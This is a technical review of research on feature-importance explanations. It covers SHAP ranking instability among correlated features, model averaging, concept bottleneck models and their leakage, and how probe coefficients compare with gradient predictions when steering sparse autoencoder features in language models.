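The paper also predicts how unequally different kinds of model divide the credit. For gradient boosting, it gives the ratio between the importance of the feature a model happens to choose first and that of another feature in the same correlated group as 1/(1 − ρ²). This rests on two assumptions that the short proof doesn't need. One is that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on a feature. The other is a formula for how many splits each feature gets. Their own measurements of the splits show how far the prediction is off:

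| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One split per tree | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

A correction factor fitted to the data brings the formula close to the results for trees with a single split. Caraker and colleagues advise treating these predictions as order-of-magnitude estimates.

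The lasso can keep more than one feature from a correlated group, so their claim that it keeps exactly one, which would make the ratio infinite, is wrong as a general rule. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and the same positive correlation with the target, the lasso gives them equal weights, unless the penalty is strong enough to remove both.

The researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify 305 theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms. This exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether XGBoost satisfies them. The short impossibility proof doesn't use any of these axioms.

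### Does conditional SHAP help?

Conditional Shapley values prevent ranking flips between exact duplicates but not between near copies, as in the earlier two-feature example. By the symmetry argument, flips can also occur between other pairs of features with equal effects and symmetric roles. Swapping two such features in a model also swaps their conditional values, so two equally good models can rank them in opposite orders.

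The experiments on this point add little. Caraker and colleagues compared two modes of the shap software, and in both the order flipped about half the time when the true coefficients were equal. But for the conditional approach they used the mode called "interventional", a term that usually refers to marginal Shapley values, and they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly implement the conditional version. Their results for unequal effects also conflict, with one table giving a flip rate of 48% and another giving zero for the same correlation of 0.9 and coefficient difference of 0.2. The argument from symmetry is sound without these experiments, but it is still unclear how much the effects must differ for the rankings to be stable.

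### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and treats features that can't be told apart as tied. The deployed model stays as it is. They suggest training at least 25 models, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%.

It did so in one of their simulations, but in another the rate was still between 3% and 4%. For the closest pair in the breast cancer data, averaging helped slowly:

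| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers had only 50 models and any average of 50 different models must use all of them. They estimate that the gap for this pair is 0.15 times the noise. At that ratio, their formula predicts that an average of 50 models would still give the wrong order 14% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 120 models.

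Averaging alone never reliably orders two equally important features, because the small difference that remains can put either one first. The analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the ratio is below 1.96. A ratio of 1.96 or more doesn't guarantee that a retrained model will keep the order. With five models and a ratio of exactly 1.96, their formula gives a 19% chance that the next model reverses it.

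Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove sampling error. Models trained on the same patients all reflect whatever is unusual about those patients, so their average can converge on a feature ranking that a new sample would reverse.

### When a flip does harm

Flips in ranking between near-duplicates don't matter if a doctor only needs to know that size is important. If perimeter and area measure almost the same thing, the doctor learns this whichever ranks first, though a combined score for the two would show it more clearly.

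It is less convincing when someone acts on the name of the top feature. A hospital might pay to measure that feature, or a biologist might spend a year studying one gene from a correlated group. Individual models can also disagree substantially. The average scores for worst perimeter and worst area are 0.940 and 0.901, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.26 across models, calculated from the paper's figures, so perimeter can look much more important than area in one model and much less important in another.

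The problem is clearest in lending, where, according to Caraker and colleagues, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the main reasons for refusing credit. They simulated 10,000 applications and trained 25 models. The applications included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43% would have received a different top reason depending on the model. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, which may not matter much to an applicant. A switch between income and debt-to-income ratio, which are also strongly correlated, would matter more, because someone can pay off debt without earning more.

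Averaging doesn't fully solve the lender's problem. If the lender is legally required to explain why it refused an applicant, the explanation should describe the model that made the decision. An average over 25 models mostly describes models that had no part in the decision, and it could name salary when the deployed model relied on the bonus. It would be better for the lender to give the deployed model's reasons and point out when two of them are too closely related to separate. The lender should also be able to justify choosing that model over equally accurate ones that would have led to other reasons, or perhaps to an approval.

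A similar distinction applies to audits for discrimination. Suppose postcode, which can act as a proxy for race, is correlated with income and about equally important. Caraker and colleagues say that an audit based on one model's SHAP ranking is then a coin flip. That is true if the audit is meant to show which feature usually ranks higher when the lender trains a model. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model should get nearly the same ranking, apart from sampling noise. If they want to know whether that model uses postcode at all, it may not matter whether postcode ranks just above or just below income.

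### Explanations read as findings about the data

Even a perfectly stable ranking describes models, but researchers often read it as a fact about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 700 business research papers that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used these methods to explain a model, including 109 in what they class as top journals. In 42% of the 150 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, claiming that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most. One paper used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to advise hotel managers on what satisfies guests.

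The 42% figure measures how often researchers draw such conclusions. To test whether SHAP and LIME can support those conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data from linear rules and checked whether the explanations had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones. The explanations typically failed these checks, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate, and the results got worse as the number of features grew. Correlated features were one of several causes of the errors.

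Part of this failure comes from comparing two different quantities. A linear model's marginal SHAP value is the weight times the feature's difference from its mean. A house with less floor area than average therefore gets a negative value for floor area, even though more space raises the price. Anyone who reads the sign as the direction of the effect will be wrong about every house smaller than average. Dividing each SHAP value by that difference recovers the weight, and Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction improved the match. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME for a single model did not work well.

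None of these corrections removed the problem completely. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses by other means. For example, the hotel manager could improve one service in some hotels but not others and compare guest satisfaction.

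## Linear heads and probes inside neural networks

Researchers can directly change a learned feature inside a neural network and measure the effect on the output, to check whether a feature with a large weight also has a large effect. By contrast, a hotel manager can test an explanation only by changing a real service.

The linear head at the end of a network computes its output from the learned features h₁, h₂ and so on:

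output = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

People often present the head as a built-in explanation because, for every input, its output is exactly the sum of b and the feature contributions wⱼhⱼ. Computing these contributions doesn't require running the model on artificial examples or fitting a surrogate.

### Contribution against weight

A feature's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. Suppose feature A has a weight of 2 and fires (takes a non-zero value) in 1% of cases, while feature B has a weight of 0.5 and fires in 60%. Both have the value 1 when they fire.

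| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Contribution when it fires | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average contribution | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A matters more in the rare cases where it fires, but B ranks higher on every measure taken over all cases. The ranking also depends on how strongly a feature fires. If A had a value of 20 when it fired, its average contribution would be 0.40, higher than B's. Doubling a learned feature's values and halving its weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the weights on learned features have no natural unit.

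With several classes, the head computes one sum per class, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between these sums. Adding 5 to a feature's weight for every class changes no probability. If a feature has a weight of 3 for "zebra" and 4 for "horse", increasing the feature therefore makes zebra less likely relative to horse, even though its weight for zebra is positive.

Learned features are also correlated, since the earlier layers compute them from the same input. If two features always fire together, their contributions can be large but opposite in sign and cancel on every real input, yet both features would rank near the top. A suppressor variable can also make a large contribution.

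### Concepts replaced by random strings

In a concept bottleneck model, the head's inputs are scores for named concepts. For example, an encoder scores an image of a bird for concepts such as "black wings", and the head predicts the species from those scores. A user can read the scores, correct one and see whether the prediction changes. Early versions were trained on images that people had labelled with concepts. Many recent ones get the scores from a model trained on images and text together, which can compare any image with any phrase.

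Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out a flaw in several of the recent designs. The encoder multiplies the image's features h by a matrix C to get the concept scores, and the head multiplies the scores by a matrix W. But

W(Ch) = (WC)h

so the two linear layers are equivalent to a single one. If there are enough concepts and their directions are varied enough, the head can choose W to reproduce whatever a classifier fitted directly to h would have computed. High accuracy is then no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

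To test this, Tapli and colleagues used photographs of 100 kinds of object. They compared concepts suggested by the language model GPT-3 with random strings of letters, and also tried words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The linear models were more than 85% accurate even with random strings or the Roman law words, and replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings barely changed the accuracy. In one example, the leading concepts for an image included "jurisprudentes" and "handle". The contributions of such concepts still add up exactly to the output.

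Despite the algebra, the choice of concepts can matter in a linear model. With only five concepts, for example, the output could depend on just five numbers. The experiment also doesn't show that the scores for sensible concepts are inaccurate.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues split the encoder into two layers and put a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between them so that the matrices no longer merge into one. With this change, random strings lowered the model's accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, and Tapli and colleagues conclude that its predictions now depend on the concepts. But the model was about 85% accurate with relevant concepts, so it must still have reached about 60% with random strings, on a task where guessing gives 1%. The ReLU reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the researchers call for further study of whether the scores contain hidden information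 about the class.

They also propose a check to run before training, which uses entropy to measure how evenly the scores are spread among each image's 100 highest-scoring concepts. The maximum entropy for 100 concepts is 4.61. The average was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The check can expose a list of concepts that doesn't fit the images, but it doesn't evaluate the head's weights.

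### Top-weighted concepts across seeds and models

Leakage is information in a concept score that goes beyond the concept. For example, scores of 0.79 and 0.81 for "black wings" both mean that the wings are black, but the difference between them might help to identify the species. Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, a model without leakage cannot be accurate.

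Part of the evidence comes from models that identify bird species from photographs. One used only 22 named concepts and had little leakage. Another added 500 unnamed features, which made leakage easy. Its training also penalised errors made when the named concepts were set to their true values, which encourages the head to use them. The leaky model was 73% accurate and the other 48%, but the two predicted the concepts almost equally well.

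Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five largest weights for each species and counted how many each model had in common with the non-leaky model:

| Model compared with the non-leaky one | Shared among the top five |
|---|---|
| Non-leaky model with another seed | 4.45 |
| Leaky model with the extra penalty | 4.31 |
| Leaky model without the extra penalty | 2.01 |

Two random sets of five from the 22 named concepts would share about 1.1 concepts on average. Leakage alone therefore does not necessarily change which concepts have the largest weights, but the training method can.

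The agreement between seeds is partly to be expected, because the head of the non-leaky model learns from the true concept labels, which are the same for every seed. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that linear heads trained on identical inputs converge towards the same solution. A list that is stable across seeds can also contain suppressors.

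The comparison also uses weights rather than contributions. The 500 unnamed features may be on a different scale from the concept scores, and even if each has a small weight, together they could contribute more than the top five. They probably account for much of the gain in accuracy from 48% to 73%. So the two models appear to use the named concepts similarly, but someone who read only the top five weights could miss much of what determines the leaky model's output. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such an explanation is partial, but argues that the explanation from a non-leaky model is also partial when its list of concepts is incomplete.

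### When the concepts are correlated

The head's weights are useful only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after, and correlation can prevent this. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe a dataset where wings always appear against a blue background. A wing detector can then use the background as evidence of wings, even though it was trained on correct labels. Espinosa Zarlenga cites Heidemann and colleagues (2023) for the broader point that the quality of these models depends on their concept annotations.

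Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez test whether concept scores mean the same thing in different models. They train several models independently, then connect the concept detector of one to the head of another. If the scores do mean the same thing, accuracy should hardly change. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled concepts, swapping lowered the standard models' accuracy by an average of 0.49 percentage points.

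The result was very different for artificial images of coloured shapes when the researchers made accurate concept scores less important during training. The models still identified the classes almost perfectly, but their concept scores matched the true concepts no better than chance, and predictions after a swap were also no better than chance. Each head's weights still gave the exact contribution of each concept score, but the concept names no longer described the scores. Training one detector with several heads at once roughly doubled the accuracy after a swap.

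The swap test can't detect the blue-background problem, because detectors that learn from the same photographs can all make the same mistake, and the swapped models will still agree. Finding the mistake would require photographs of wings against other backgrounds.

### A head and a probe

The network multiplies its features by the linear head's weights to produce the output, so adding 1 to a feature at the head's input changes the output by exactly that feature's weight. A linear probe has the same formula, but researchers fit it separately after training, and the network never uses its weights. Adding 1 to a feature with a large probe coefficient may therefore leave the network's output unchanged.

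Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. Two features always have the same value, and the output is a copy of the second. A probe that predicts the output from the first feature has a coefficient of 1 and makes no errors, but editing that feature does not change the output.

The coefficient can also have the wrong sign, as in the derivations for linear models. If a head computes 2h₁ − h₂ from standardised features with a correlation of 0.8, a probe that uses only h₂ has a coefficient of −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, although raising h₂ alone lowers the output. A probe given both features would recover the head's weights. This is rarely possible deeper in a network, because there are thousands of features and the later layers aren't linear.

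Many probes predict a label, such as the topic of a sentence, instead of the model's own output. If such a probe is accurate, the features contain information about the label, but later layers may not use it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The intervention experiment by Guo and colleagues concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each position in the text, every layer produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Single numbers in this list are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of many learned directions:

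activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the fixed direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly the feature fires at that position. Sparse means few features fire at once. In one autoencoder from the study, an average of 32 of 131,072 features fire at each position. Researchers look for features that match a recognisable concept, such as a language or a country.

These features lie many layers before the output, so they have no head weights to read off. Researchers usually look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones vary with it across texts, for instance with correlations or probes. They then try to control the behaviour by editing those features. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, and ablation sets the feature's zⱼ to zero.

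Guo and colleagues tested whether the evidence used to find a feature predicts the effect of editing it. They studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one autoencoder for each model, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, then used another 1,755 to measure how editing those features changed the log-probability of the correct answer, standardised within each task.

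For each feature, a probe predicted the outcome from the activation's component along dⱼ at the prompt's final position. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. If they had mixed all the prompts of a task, the coefficients would have mostly reflected differences in answer and prompt length.

The alternative prediction used the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each number in the activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit predicts the effect of a small change. Guo and colleagues call the average of this prediction over prompts the intervention attribution.

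### What steering and ablation did

The researchers used Disentangled Feature Importance to select 756 feature-task pairs. The table's middle column compares the size of the gradient prediction for steering with that of the probe coefficient. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the correct sign when the researchers ablated one feature at a time.

| Model | Gradient prediction as a share of the probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
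|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Guo and colleagues checked the steering predictions against real effects by steering each feature slightly in both directions for another 380 pairs with especially large probe coefficients. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect. The gradient prediction was closer to the real effect than the coefficient was for all 380 pairs.

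This success is almost guaranteed for such small steps, because a gradient is by definition the slope for tiny changes. The steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are more informative. When the step was as large as the feature's strongest activation on any test prompt, the gradient prediction across the 756 pairs was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that step, this rose to 65% to 74%. Even then, the gradient prediction was nearly always closer to the truth than the probe coefficient.

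Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which makes the probe look worse than a coin toss in the ablation results, with rates of 17% to 35%. The probe takes only the final position as input, so it predicts zero whenever the feature isn't active there, whereas the ablation removes the feature at almost every position. Their breakdown by feature allows a fairer comparison. Both methods predicted a non-negligible average effect in 331 pairs, and they agreed on its sign in 217 of them, or about two-thirds. That is better than chance, but still a poor basis for deciding whether to strengthen or suppress a feature.

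Sampling noise can't explain the overall gap. If the true coefficients equalled the gradient predictions, noise alone would have given median ratios of about 7% to 23%, well above the 3% to 5% in the table. The evidence for single features is weaker, because only 227 of the 756 pairs individually had a statistically significant gap. Noise could also explain much of the disagreement about steering direction. Among the 141 pairs where both numbers were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

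### Which part of the gap comes from correlation

Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions divides exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − gradient prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt. The omitted-variable term arises when the edit changes something other than what normally varies with the probe's input. The edit-gradient covariance arises when prompts that receive larger edits are also more or less sensitive to them. The paper has a small example of each:

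| Non-zero term | Feature values and output | Edit | Probe prediction | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The feature is −1 or 1, and the output is its cube | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | Two features are identical, and the output is the second | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | The feature is 0 or 2, and the output is a quarter of its square | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

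The probe can be right even when its prediction differs from the gradient's. In the last example, setting the feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half the cases and changes nothing in the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicts. The gradient prediction is twice as large because it extrapolates the slope at 2 down to 0.

The omitted-variable term accounts for correlated activations. When a feature's score is higher on natural prompts, everything correlated with it tends to change too, including activations at other positions. The probe coefficient reflects all of these changes, which make up the activation pattern from the derivations for linear models, whereas steering moves the activation in one direction at one position. For a linear head, the omitted-variable term would be the only non-zero term, since the slope is the same everywhere.

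In the experiment it was not the only one. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so the edit-gradient covariance is zero and only two terms remain. Their median sizes, as a share of the probe coefficient, were:

| Model | Omitted-variable term | Stein residual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51% | 61% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% |

Because the gradient predictions were small, the gap was nearly as large as the coefficient. For a typical feature, the term that contains correlation was therefore about 40% to 60% as large as the gap, and the term from curvature was larger in all four models. The two columns don't add up to 100% because they are separate medians and the terms can partly cancel. For the 380 pairs with large coefficients, the omitted-variable term was 51% to 65% of the coefficient and the Stein residual was 40% to 73%.

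The activations were correlated. Guo and colleagues estimate that the variance inflation factor was above 10 for at least 96% of the selected features in every model, and its median was between 78 and 142. Because of this correlation, the probe's coefficient for the final position changed sign in 108 of 361 pairs when the researchers added the same feature's scores at other positions as inputs. The gradient prediction stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on which other scores the probe includes.

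For ablation, the omitted-variable term is a poorer measure of correlation because it also includes edits at positions the probe ignores. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the part from ignored positions was the largest component of the gap, at 37% to 45% of the terms' combined size. If a feature never fires at the final position, the term is just the predicted effect of the edits elsewhere, and correlation does not affect it. Probes that averaged the scores over all positions largely avoided this problem, but they still greatly overstated the effects.

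### What observation leaves undetermined

Better probes can't fully solve the problem, because recorded activations and outputs don't always determine what an edit will do. Guo and colleagues prove this by adding a term that is zero at every observed point, the same kind of term that left the wage model undetermined. If the observed activations never vary in some direction, steering in that direction could have any effect, depending on the term.

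In their experiment, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. Much of this is because each group had at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, while even GPT-2 has 768 numbers at each position. The figure would fall with more prompts per group, although the observed activations might still never vary in some directions. The gradient doesn't have this problem because it is computed from the network itself.

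### Choosing which feature to edit

The gap also affects which features people select. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Disentangled Feature Importance ranked one feature first for this task, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, under a rule that required the gradient-based selection to have the larger effect, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

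A broader comparison selected sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by Disentangled Feature Importance in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out zero. The comparison favours the gradient because its sets were chosen to maximise the predicted effect of ablation, which Disentangled Feature Importance wasn't designed to do. A larger effect on the answer's probability also isn't necessarily more useful.

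The researchers also checked how often each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect per unit first. For steps of one standard deviation, the gradient did so in all 28 combinations, compared with 4 for Disentangled Feature Importance, 2 for the probe coefficient and about 3 for a random choice. When the step equalled the feature's strongest activation, the gradient was right in 16 combinations. At five times that size it was right in only 5, because the slope at the starting point no longer described how the output changed that far away.
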